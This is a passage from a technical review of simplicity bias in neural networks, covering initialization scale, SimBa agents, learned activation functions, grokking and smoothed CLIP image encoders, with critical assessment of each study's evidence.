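The effect of the initial weights on accuracy depends on the training procedure. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5 percent of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data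 instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was 4.3 percentage points with Adam and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe, which reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

Das and colleagues present this as a test of whether the initial simplicity bias survives training, but a change in the prior over functions probably does not explain the differences between their networks. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, so making a layer's weights 25 times larger leaves its initial output essentially unchanged. It also makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each step of plain gradient descent is 25² = 625 times smaller relative to the weights. The accuracy losses therefore look more like a result of lazy training than of a preference for complex functions.

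### Transformers

Teney and colleagues also examined GPT-2, a 2019 transformer language model. They gave it random weights and a single random token (a word or piece of a word), then had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. They averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences, each generated with new random weights.

The standard model, which uses GELU, produced relatively simple sequences, as Goldblum and colleagues had found. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. With Gaussian activations, complexity started low but rose above that of most other activations as the layer normalization scaling factor increased. Adding layers magnified these differences. Attention, which multiplies internal values together, probably increases complexity, while layer normalization and residual connections reduce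 it.

Teney and colleagues suggest that this bias might explain why language models tend to repeat themselves. They did not train any of the modified transformers, so the experiment gives no evidence about how the changes would affect accuracy.

### SimBa: strengthening the bias

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen the simplicity bias in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many such agents contain an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. Both were usually small, plain networks because larger ones often did worse.

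SimBa rescales each input using a running average and variance, passes the result through residual blocks with layer normalization, and normalizes once more before the output. Lee and colleagues measured simplicity with the *Neural Redshift* code, taking the inverse of the Fourier score averaged over 100 random initializations. They then trained agents for a million steps to control simulated humanoids and dogs, on tasks with a maximum return of 1,000.

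Adding residual connections to a plain network raised its simplicity score and increased its average return by 50 points. Layer normalization raised the return by 150 points, and all the components together raised it by 550. As the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, the plain ones got worse on the humanoid tasks, while SimBa improved. Widening the critic generally helped more than deepening it, which fits the finding that depth, unlike width, can raise complexity. Enlarging the actor tended to hurt performance, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor's target function may be simpler than the critic's.

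The input rescaling does not fit the simplicity explanation. Removing it made performance much worse but raised the simplicity score. Lee and colleagues suspect that their measure misses the benefit of rescaling, because they score networks on evenly spread inputs and rescaling is meant for uneven ones. Across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million weights each, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54, so the score accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in return. Among the architectures with input rescaling, the correlation was 0.79, or about 62 percent of the variation.

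Normalization may have helped by keeping the networks trainable, whether or not it made their functions simpler. An agent's data keep changing as its behaviour changes, and networks trained this way can gradually lose their ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Lee and colleagues found many inactive units and very large internal values in the plain networks, and fewer inactive units and smaller values in SimBa. The simplicity scores were measured before training, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

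### SimBa's successors

The explanation for later versions shifted towards trainability. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which rescales both the weights and the internal values to a fixed length. Its average score on 57 control tasks was 0.892, against 0.780 for SimBa. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to stable optimization, because SimBa's weights and gradients fluctuated widely during training and SimbaV2's did not. Removing the input normalization lowered the score to 0.809. Removing the reward rescaling lowered it to 0.852, although reward rescaling changes only the training signal and has no effect on which functions a random network computes. *Momba* (2026) applies SimbaV2's components to tasks with several objectives.

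In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a plain critic and added, one after another, residual blocks, two kinds of normalization, a new way of predicting and scaling rewards, and limits on the weights. The loss became better conditioned at every step, meaning its steepness varied less between directions, and performance improved. They attribute the gains to this stability too.

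In *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the same group ablates a version that learns from images, which allows a direct comparison between parts that should affect simplicity and parts that should not.

| Version of V-Simba | Average score on 29 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.549 |
| Without residual connections | 0.526 |
| Without reward scaling | 0.519 |
| Without the categorical critic | 0.504 |
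| Without normalization layers | 0.492 |
| Without weight decay | 0.492 |

The categorical critic predicts a distribution of future reward instead of a single number. Kim and colleagues cite a bias towards simple solutions as one benefit of residual connections and weight decay. Yet removing residual connections lowered performance no more than removing reward scaling did. Each figure is an average over only three random seeds, with a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

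The best sign that SimBa changes what trained networks do comes from walking robots. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) compared SimBa with plain networks that earned similar returns, measuring jitter as the share of joint movement at frequencies above 10 hertz. In simulations of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot, SimBa controllers had about half as much jitter and tracked the commanded speed equally well or better. Jitter was also lower in tests of five controllers of each kind on a physical Spot. The researchers hypothesize that SimBa's preference for low-frequency functions produces smoother actions, but its input rescaling and more stable training could also have made the movements smoother.

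## Activation functions learned for each dataset

SimBa's designers chose its components by hand, but in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues let an optimizer shape the activation function for each dataset. They chose the activation function because their earlier work had found that, of all the components, it has the largest effect on the complexity a network is biased toward. If the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits a dataset, the search should improve little on ReLU. Otherwise, it should find an activation function with which networks generalize better and compute more complex functions.

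### How the search works

The learned activation is a linear spline, a curve made of straight segments joined at control points. Typically, about 50 control points are spaced evenly between −5 and 5, roughly 0.2 apart, and the search adjusts their heights. If the curve's height is 0.5 at an input of 1.0 and 0.9 at an input of 1.2, a unit that receives 1.1 outputs 0.7. The curve can take the shape of a ReLU, a sine wave or a jagged line. Many earlier methods represented the curve with a small ReLU network, which has a simplicity bias of its own.

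The search repeats four steps:

1. Draw new random weights for the network, and split the training data into a training part and a validation part.
2. In the inner loop, train the weights on the training part while the activation stays fixed.
3. In the outer loop, measure the error on the validation part, calculate how it would change if each control point moved, and move the points in the direction that reduces it.
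4. Start again with one more inner training step than before, and stop when validation performance gets worse.

In symbols, the search looks for the heights ψ that minimize

average of L_val(θ(ψ), ψ),

where θ(ψ) stands for the weights that the inner loop reaches with that activation, L_val is the validation error, and the average runs over random weights and data splits. Starting from new weights each time keeps the activation from adapting to one particular initialization. Teney and colleagues then freeze the activation, train new networks with it in the ordinary way, and compare them with ReLU networks.

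The search often gets stuck in poor solutions, so Teney and colleagues run it several times with different settings, starting from either a flat line at zero or a ReLU. They keep the activation that does best on validation data after full retraining. Picking the best of several attempts could produce an apparent gain by luck, so they checked how much of the gain came from this selection. On one task, most of it did not, since ReLU networks scored 53.1 percent, the learned activations averaged 56.6 percent, and the best of them scored 57.2 percent.

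Teney and colleagues measure complexity only after the search, using total variation, and they warn that inductive bias and simplicity bias are not interchangeable terms. An activation may improve accuracy by making functions more complex or in some other way. The search also favours fast learning, because the inner loop stops well before training converges.

### Image classification

Teney and colleagues first ran the search on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers and residual connections. The learned activations hardly changed the accuracy, with slight improvements on SVHN and CIFAR-10. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU. When it started from zero, it found wavelets (short bursts of oscillation), which look nothing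 like a ReLU but worked about as well.

Teney and colleagues plotted the test accuracy of many trained networks against their total variation, a measure of complexity. On MNIST, the accuracies ranged from about 94 to 97 percent and showed no correlation with complexity. ReLU networks were close to the best.

This is evidence that ReLU is near-optimal for these datasets, but it does not measure how much accuracy a network would lose with a weaker simplicity bias. The search looks for activations that raise accuracy, so it is not designed to find ones that lower it. Measuring the loss requires deliberately raising complexity, as Mingard and colleagues did with larger initial weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* describes work by Teney and colleagues as showing that a simplicity prior improves performance on image tasks, which is a stronger claim than the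 search results support. The wavelets' success suggests that quite different activations can do equally well on these images.

A separate search at Google DeepMind also arrived at GELU. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, had language models write candidate activations as computer code, starting from ReLU. They scored each candidate on shifted data from small artificial tasks, for example by training on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and testing on inputs between 0.5 and 1. The search frequently rediscovered GELU and then added ripples to it. One result was

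GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx)).

They then tried the activations in established networks on larger benchmarks, including ImageNet and CLRS-30. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned to carry out algorithms can handle larger inputs than it saw in training.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) | CLRS-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 94.7 | 73.5 | 86.2 |
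| GELU | 94.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 |
| GELU with ripples | 94.8 | 73.9 | 88.7 |

The ripples made no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered GELU's accuracy on ImageNet, but they helped on the shifted data in CLRS-30. Vitvitskyi and colleagues also found an activation that did far better than the rippled ones on the artificial tasks but worse than ReLU on all the larger benchmarks. Success on small shifted datasets therefore does not always carry over to larger benchmarks.

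### The same images as a regression task

Regression means predicting a number instead of choosing among classes. Teney and colleagues kept the same images but gave each network a single output, which had to match the class number. They rounded the output to the nearest class number to calculate accuracy.

This makes the task harder because similar images can have distant numbers. In Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6. Pullovers are class 2 and coats are class 4, so for an image that could be either, a network may output 3, the class for dresses. The output has to change abruptly between similar images, which a preference for smooth functions discourages.

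The learned activations now helped on all four datasets. These are the accuracies of networks with four hidden layers:

| Activation | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four together | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

The new activations had many irregular kinks. Networks with them computed more complex functions than ReLU networks, and accuracy rose with complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that ReLU's simplicity bias partly explains why regression is difficult.

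The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plots include networks trained for different numbers of steps. Early in training, a regression network probably produces similar outputs for every image, so its accuracy and total variation are both low. Further training would raise both, whatever the activation function.

Many of these networks also failed to fit their training data. In the plots, training accuracy reaches only about 80 percent on MNIST and 40 percent on CIFAR-10. The learned activations may therefore have helped mainly by letting the networks fit the data. A test on Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer supports this explanation. An activation optimized for training error reached 56.7 percent accuracy, almost matching the 57.2 percent reached by one optimized for validation error, while ReLU reached 53.1 percent. Difficulty in fitting an abrupt function is still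 a drawback of favouring simple ones, but it is a different problem from choosing the wrong function among those that fit the data.

On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same total variation, so the search had also changed something that total variation does not measure.

The activations were also specific to their datasets. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7 to 57.6 percent. Teney and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a dataset and an activation learned on a different dataset, and only four beat ReLU.

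### Tabular data

Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tables of data, such as bank records. A decision tree tests individual columns in sequence, so its prediction can change abruptly when one value crosses a threshold. Demand for electricity, for instance, may change greatly from one day of the week to the next. Teney and colleagues suspected that the simplicity bias makes such jumps hard for networks to learn.

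The study compared several kinds of model on 16 real classification datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. Networks with adjusted activations matched boosted trees on average. Even a tanh network with a tuned prefactor, the multiplier that controls complexity in *Neural Redshift*, improved on ReLU. The tanh result supports the complexity explanation better than the spline results do, because tuning a single number gives the search much less freedom to improve the network in other ways.

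The most accurate networks applied a separate learned curve to each column of the data before the first layer, and they sometimes beat the tree-based models. Teney and colleagues mapped the outputs of these networks and found sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, like those of a decision tree. ReLU networks produced the smoothest maps. The sharp boundaries are more complex than those of ReLU networks, but they also align with individual columns, and that alignment may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

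The complexity at which accuracy peaked differed between datasets. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, accuracy peaked at low complexity, and ReLU networks did quite well. On another credit dataset, it peaked at higher complexity, and the learned activations improved accuracy more. Two housing datasets fell in between. "Low" and "high" are relative to other networks trained on the same dataset. Total variation depends on the distance between examples, so the complexity scores are not evidence that one dataset needs a more complex function than another.

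These peaks fit the idea of a preferred complexity. However, the learned activations gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, including those where low complexity worked best, so higher complexity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Teney and colleagues also made random changes to the weights of networks trained on a dataset of electricity prices. The changes produced functions even more complex than the learned one in the best network, but much simpler functions in the less accurate networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the best network's architecture makes complex functions common among the possible weight settings, and therefore easier for training to find.

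### The MNIST-CIFAR collages

Teney and colleagues used the collages, which pair an easy digit with a harder photograph, to test whether a new activation function could change which cue a network uses. They trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on all ten classes from each dataset. ReLU networks again relied on the digits, and their accuracy was no better than chance (10 percent) when only the photograph was informative.

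Teney and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with validation images in which only the digit predicted the label and once with images in which only the photograph did. The activation from the first search steered networks towards the digits, and the one from the second steered them towards the photographs. Changing the activation alone could therefore improve accuracy on shifted data. But the networks steered towards the photographs did not match ReLU networks trained on data where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

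The search also needed validation images in which the digit was useless, so someone had to know which cue was spurious. Teney and colleagues do not present the search as a method for handling distribution shift. They also do not report the complexity of these networks, so the experiment shows that the activation function can redirect learning, but not that greater complexity was the reason.

### Modular arithmetic and grokking

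Grokking is when a network reaches high accuracy on its training data but fails on new examples until many training steps later, when its test accuracy rises sharply. Researchers usually observe it on small algorithmic tasks. Teney and colleagues proposed that it happens when the network's inductive bias does not match the target, so the network memorizes the examples long before it finds the rule.

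In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, networks had to add two numbers from 0 to 26 and give the remainder after division by 27. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and trained on 80 percent of the 729 possible pairs. With an activation learned for the task, they converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on test data, known as grokking, almost disappeared. The advantage held across different network widths and amounts of training data. Some networks with learned activations later lost test accuracy as training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked stayed accurate. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

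The tenfold figure may depend on the training settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that four-layer networks with GELU grokked 4.32 times as fast as those with ReLU under one group of settings. The advantage did not appear under another group, which had four times as much weight decay and a different width and learning rate. Teney and colleagues used no weight decay. Their search also favours activations that learn fast, so some gain in speed is to be expected.

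They extended the test to 22 algorithmic tasks and tried every learned activation on every task.

| Activation | Average score over 22 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 19.9 |
| Learned for a single task, average of 22 activations | 54.0 |
| Learned for a single task, worst and best | 22.2 and 80.5 |
| Learned for all tasks together | 61.5 |

A shared activation raised the average from 19.9 to 61.5 percent. Teney and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but they describe the underlying grid as showing convergence speed on tasks that ReLU can solve and accuracy on the others, so the averages probably mix the two. The best activation learned for one task scored well above the shared one, which suggests that the search for a shared activation did not find the best solution.

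The activations also transferred well because the tasks were closely related. Sixteen of the 22 tasks involve remainders after division by 27 or 53, and the other six combine rearrangements of four or five objects.

The curves learned for modular addition looked like sine waves, with a frequency that varied with the divisor. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, show why a sine is so useful here. If s is the sum and p the divisor, sin(2πs/p) returns to the same value whenever s increases by p. With p = 27, sums of 3 and 30 give the same output, as they should. A sine network with two hidden units can therefore add any fixed number of terms exactly. In the setting they study, a ReLU network that adds m terms needs at least

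(m − p) / (p + 2)

hidden units. For 1,000 terms and a divisor of 10, that is at least 83.

This bound does not cover sums of only two numbers, such as those in the tasks above. In experiments, though, Huang and Li also found that sine networks learned from fewer examples than ReLU networks. When they trained networks on sums of 2 to 19 terms, the sine networks remained almost perfect on much longer sums, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. The improvement on modular addition may therefore come from an activation that repeats in the same way as the target, a match that a general increase in complexity would not necessarily provide.

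### From small networks to transformers

Teney and colleagues chose small, fully connected networks so that other components would not obscure the effect of the activation function. They ran every experiment on one laptop. Convolutional networks and transformers have their own biases, which could strengthen or cancel that effect.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier study as limited to small networks and toy data, and extends its method to transformers. Teney, Jiang and colleagues train several transformers at once with a shared activation function, which they adjust using held-out data. They then freeze the function and train new models with it from scratch.

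The new transformers learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard ones. They also varied less between random seeds, and on some tasks they reached perfect test accuracy where standard transformers fitted the training data but made errors on new examples. These gains mostly disappeared when Teney and colleagues used an activation learned for one task on another, and many combinations did worse than the standard design. The tasks ranged from checking brackets to copying sequences and were more varied than the 22 in the earlier study, which probably explains why the activations transferred less well.

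The gains on language were much smaller. On simple children's stories, the best activations changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size, and most improvements were below one point. Gains on code were larger relative to what a standard activation contributes. When the search started from GELU, it usually found a slightly better curve nearby, so GELU is close to a local optimum for language but not at one.

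Teney and colleagues also tested the method on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with transformers of up to 162 million weights. In the largest, validation loss fell from 3.72 with either ReLU or GELU to 3.68 with the learned activation. In the smallest, with 91 million weights, the learned activation and GELU both scored 4.00. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data. The results add to the evidence that other activations can improve accuracy, but they don't show that complexity is the reason, because the complexity of the functions that the transformers learned was not measured.

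## Smoother and sharper versions of a pretrained image model

The experiments described so far mostly trained small networks from scratch. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (September 2025), Xiaoguang Chang, Teng Wang and Changyin Sun instead modified CLIP, a family of image models already trained on a huge collection of captioned photographs. A stronger simplicity bias usually raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, but it made the models easier to fool with deliberately altered ones.

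### CLIP and the two controls

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to produce similar outputs for matching images and captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible class, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training examples from the task.

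Chang and colleagues used three image encoders. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks with ReLU activations. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

In the ResNets, they replaced every ReLU with a smoothed version that Hu, Gamba and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, had designed for networks that are already trained:

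f(x) = ½ · x · σ(βx / (1 − β)) + ½ · (1 − β) · ln(1 + exp(x / (1 − β))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At β = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. For inputs of −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU outputs 0, 0 and 1, while the smoothed version with β = 0.7 outputs about −0.04, 0.10 and 0.96. The formula averages two smooth activations because one of them shifts a unit's average output down and the other shifts it up. Either shift alone would build up from layer to layer and disturb weights that had been learned with ReLU.

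The smoothed ReLU does not suit the ViT, so the ViT experiments instead multiplied the output scale of every normalization layer by an extra factor between 0.9 and 1.5. A larger factor should raise complexity, as it does in untrained networks.

Since β cannot exceed 1, all the ResNet experiments strengthen the simplicity bias beyond its default. Only the ViT runs with a factor above 1 weaken it.

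### Sensitivity to coarse and fine detail

Chang and colleagues first tried total variation, calculated from the model's score for the label as one photograph blends into another. The result hardly depended on β. They explain why with a Taylor expansion, which writes the change in a function's output after a small step δ as

f(x + δ) − f(x) = f′(x)δ + f″(x)δ²/2 + …

A function's output can change a lot because of its linear term or because of its higher-order terms, which describe curvature. For example, 4x and 3x + 10x² both rise by 0.4 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, but only the second is curved. Total variation therefore cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

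Their alternative uses the frequencies within the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. They split each photograph into low, middle and high bands, covering 0–25, 25–80 and 80–100 percent of the maximum frequency. They then blended only one band at a time from the first photograph to the second and calculated

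S(band) = average of Σ |change in score at each step| / (distance between the two photographs in that band).

Their measure of simplicity bias is S(low) / S(high). A higher ratio means that the model responds more to coarse content relative to fine detail. These are the values after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Settings compared | Low-to-high ratio | Total variation score |
|---|---|---|---|
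| ResNet-50 | β = 1 → 0.6 | 1.59 → 2.42 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1 → 0.6 | 0.57 → 1.34 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | factor 1.5 → 0.9 | 2.64 → 3.31 | 0.28 → 0.32 |

The ratio rose at every step except one. It dipped in ResNet-101 at β = 0.8, which Chang and colleagues attribute to possible numerical instability. In ResNet-50, sensitivity fell by about a third at high frequencies but only 2 percent at low frequencies. Chang and colleagues think total variation did not reflect the change because the response to low frequencies makes up most of the total.

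The two controls clearly change the ratio, but it is doubtful whether the ratio measures simplicity. A function that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour responds mainly to fine detail, yet it is linear and so about as simple as a function can be. The Fourier score in *Neural Redshift* measures how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, not what kind of image content the model uses.

It is also unclear whether smoothing a ReLU simplifies a network. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so it has curvature only at the joins. Hu and colleagues prove that smoothing adds curvature between the joins, which they present as a gain in expressive power. The smoothed network is arguably more complex under Chang and colleagues' definition, which measures complexity by the relative size of a function's highest-order derivative.

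Another difficulty is that CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide, while these CLIP models take images 224 pixels wide. The photographs therefore have to be enlarged sevenfold, which adds no real detail. If the images were split into bands after being enlarged, nearly all the real content was in the low band, and the high band mostly contained traces of the resizing.

### Accuracy without retraining

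Chang and colleagues first smoothed the ResNets without any further training and tested them on eight zero-shot tasks. At the best β for each task, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 1.2 for ResNet-101. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. ResNet-50 rose from 70.4 to 73.5 percent on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-101 rose from 56.1 to 61.5 percent on PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images. No amount of smoothing helped on four of the 16 combinations of model and task. The average gains are probably overstated, because the best score was picked for each task from options that included the unmodified model, so the result could not be worse than the original.

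They also tested ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the low frequencies. Smoothing the model raised accuracy on these images by 7.1 points, a larger gain than on the complete images, and reduced the contribution of the other two bands. This supports their view that smoothing shifts the model towards coarse content. Smoothing ResNet-101 also raised accuracy on the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, but it made the middle band less useful, so the unmodified model remained the best overall.

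Hu and colleagues ran a fairer test on ResNets trained on ImageNet, choosing β on separate validation images. They froze each network and trained only a new final layer on 12 datasets. Average accuracy rose from 73.96 to 75.34 percent for ResNet-18, from 76.24 to 76.92 for ResNet-50, and only from 76.52 to 76.55 for ResNet-152, the largest of the three.

### Fine-tuning on small photographs and wildlife cameras

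In the main experiments, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image encoder for ten passes through the training data, with modified activations or normalization. They fine-tuned one set of models on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10 itself and on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later datasets that other researchers built to resemble it. They fine-tuned the second set on iWildCam, a dataset of animal pictures from automatic cameras, whose shifted test images come from cameras at different locations. The iWildCam results are F1 scores, which combine the share of each species' images that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct.

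| Model and setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR average | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 (default) | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 90.74 | 42.47 | 27.41 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.9 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 91.04 | 46.20 | 27.01 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.8 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 91.79 | 44.95 | 28.02 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | 92.05 | – | – |
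| ResNet-50, β = 0.6 | 96.58 | 91.15 | 87.40 | 91.71 | – | – |
| ViT, factor 0.9 | 98.04 | 94.70 | 89.25 | 93.99 | 44.29 | 26.63 |
| ViT, factor 1 (default) | 98.12 | 93.90 | 89.05 | 93.69 | 45.84 | 24.70 |
| ViT, factor 1.1 | 97.99 | 93.90 | 88.90 | 93.60 | 46.90 | 26.55 |
| ViT, factor 1.2 | 97.85 | 93.90 | 89.30 | 93.68 | 45.28 | 26.63 |

Smoothing improved ResNet-50's accuracy on all three CIFAR test sets, and the average peaked at β = 0.7. ResNet-101's average rose similarly, from 91.79 at β = 1 to 92.67 at β = 0.7. The gains in percentage points were larger on the shifted sets, but error rates there were also higher to begin with. Between β = 1 and β = 0.7, ResNet-50's error rate fell by about 17 percent on CIFAR-10, 21 percent on CIFAR-10.1 and 8 percent on CIFAR-10.2, so the benefit was not specific to shifted data.

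The iWildCam results are less consistent. At β = 0.9, ResNet-50 gained 3.7 points on images from familiar cameras and lost 0.4 on images from new ones. At the same setting, ResNet-101 rose from 44.39 to 48.02 on familiar cameras and from 27.47 to 30.93 on new ones, but most of its gain on new cameras disappeared at β = 0.8.

Weakening the ViT's simplicity bias lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 98.12 percent at the default to 97.99 at a factor of 1.1 and 97.85 at 1.2. On iWildCam, both scores were higher at 1.1 than at the default. Chang and colleagues count this among the benefits of a stronger simplicity bias, although a factor of 1.1 makes the bias weaker.

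They suggest that small, blurry CIFAR photographs need more attention to coarse content, while the detailed wildlife photographs need less. The ViT already had the highest low-to-high ratio, so on iWildCam it would benefit from a change in the opposite direction to the ResNets. This fits the idea of a preferred complexity, but two results count against it. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 did best at the same values of β on each benchmark, although their default ratios differed almost threefold. The ViT's score on new cameras was identical at factors of 0.9 and 1.2, almost the same at 1.1, and clearly lower only at the default, which looks more like one unlucky training run than a preference for complexity.

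Chang and colleagues give no error bars for these accuracies. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so the choice of images alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and differences between training runs add to that. ResNet-50's steady rise on CIFAR-10 is fairly convincing, but most of the ViT differences are too small to interpret. Another option is to penalize complexity directly. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* reports better accuracy on shifted data from fine-tuning CLIP with a penalty on effective degree.

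### Corrupted images

The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models were also tested on images with nine kinds of damage, including blur, fog and noise. Both ResNets had their highest average accuracy at β = 0.8, where ResNet-50 rose from 79.70 to 81.25 percent and ResNet-101 from 84.20 to 85.65 percent. The ViT was most accurate at its default, averaging 91.35 percent.

In all three models, accuracy on images with shot noise, which adds random speckles like those in a photograph taken in poor light, was lowest at the setting with the strongest simplicity bias. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 38.64 percent at β = 1 to 26.22 percent at β = 0.7. This is surprising because much of this noise is fine-grained, so a model that responds less to fine detail should tolerate it better.

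### The opposite trend under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image to cause a misclassification. Gradient-based attacks calculate how each pixel affects the model's error and move every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Chang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM makes the change in one step. BIM and PGD take several smaller steps, and PGD starts from a random point near the image. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one. Chang and colleagues also used Pixle, which rearranges pixels and needs only the model's output scores.

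| Attack | ResNet-50, β = 1 | ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | ViT, factor 1.5 | ViT, factor 1 | ViT, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41.21 | 26.59 | 32.54 | 21.72 | 17.33 |
| FGSM | 53.90 | 49.28 | 50.81 | 49.43 | 46.24 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.52 | 17.74 | 20.94 | 16.71 | 13.47 |
| BIM | 88.29 | 86.32 | 87.54 | 83.17 | 80.40 |
| Pixle | 15.56 | 3.64 | 90.57 | 92.59 | 90.61 |

Accuracy under all four gradient-based attacks was generally higher in the versions with the weaker simplicity bias. The ViT results are especially relevant because a factor of 1.5 raises complexity above the default. But ResNet-101 was most accurate under all four attacks at β = 0.9, and the ViT did worse at a factor of 1.2 than at 1 under two of them.

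Chang and colleagues cite Madry and colleagues' argument that classifying adversarial examples correctly requires more complex boundaries between classes. That argument is about the complexity a network needs when it learns from such examples. These models never trained on any, so there is little reason to expect their extra complexity to put the boundaries in the right places.

The result also conflicts with *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that CLIP is more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks than to low-frequency ones. Attacks restricted to low frequencies had to change pixels by up to 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255. A model that is less sensitive to high frequencies should therefore be harder to attack.

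### Could gradient masking explain it?

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for an attack, so the attack fails even though small, damaging changes to the image exist. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) describes how high curvature can cause this, because the gradient may be small at the original image but grow quickly a short distance away. The model then looks more robust than it is. ReLU may cause similar trouble because its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this jump weakens adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and recommends smooth replacements for ReLU. Smoothing CLIP could therefore have made the attacks work better without making the model more fragile.

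Some results suggest that the attacks were not at full strength. BIM repeats the FGSM step, so it should do at least as much damage, but ResNet-50 kept 88.29 percent accuracy under BIM and only 53.90 percent under FGSM. BIM had access to ResNet-50's own gradients, yet it also did less damage than PGD images made for ResNet-101, which reduced the unmodified ResNet-50 to 53.85 percent. When Nie and colleagues attacked zero-shot CLIP with 50 steps of PGD and about half the pixel limit, average accuracy fell to 0.0 percent in each of four groups of datasets. That is far below the 21.72 percent that Chang and colleagues report for the default ViT, although the models Nie and colleagues attacked were not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

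Attacks made on one model and tested on another give weak evidence for the same conclusion. When Chang and colleagues made PGD images with a smoothed ResNet-50 (β = 0.7), the unmodified ResNet-101 classified 53.54 percent of them correctly, versus 55.30 percent for images from the default ResNet-50. Better gradients might produce more effective attacks, but the difference is small, and with ResNet-101 as the source, smoothing to β = 0.9 made the attacks slightly less effective.

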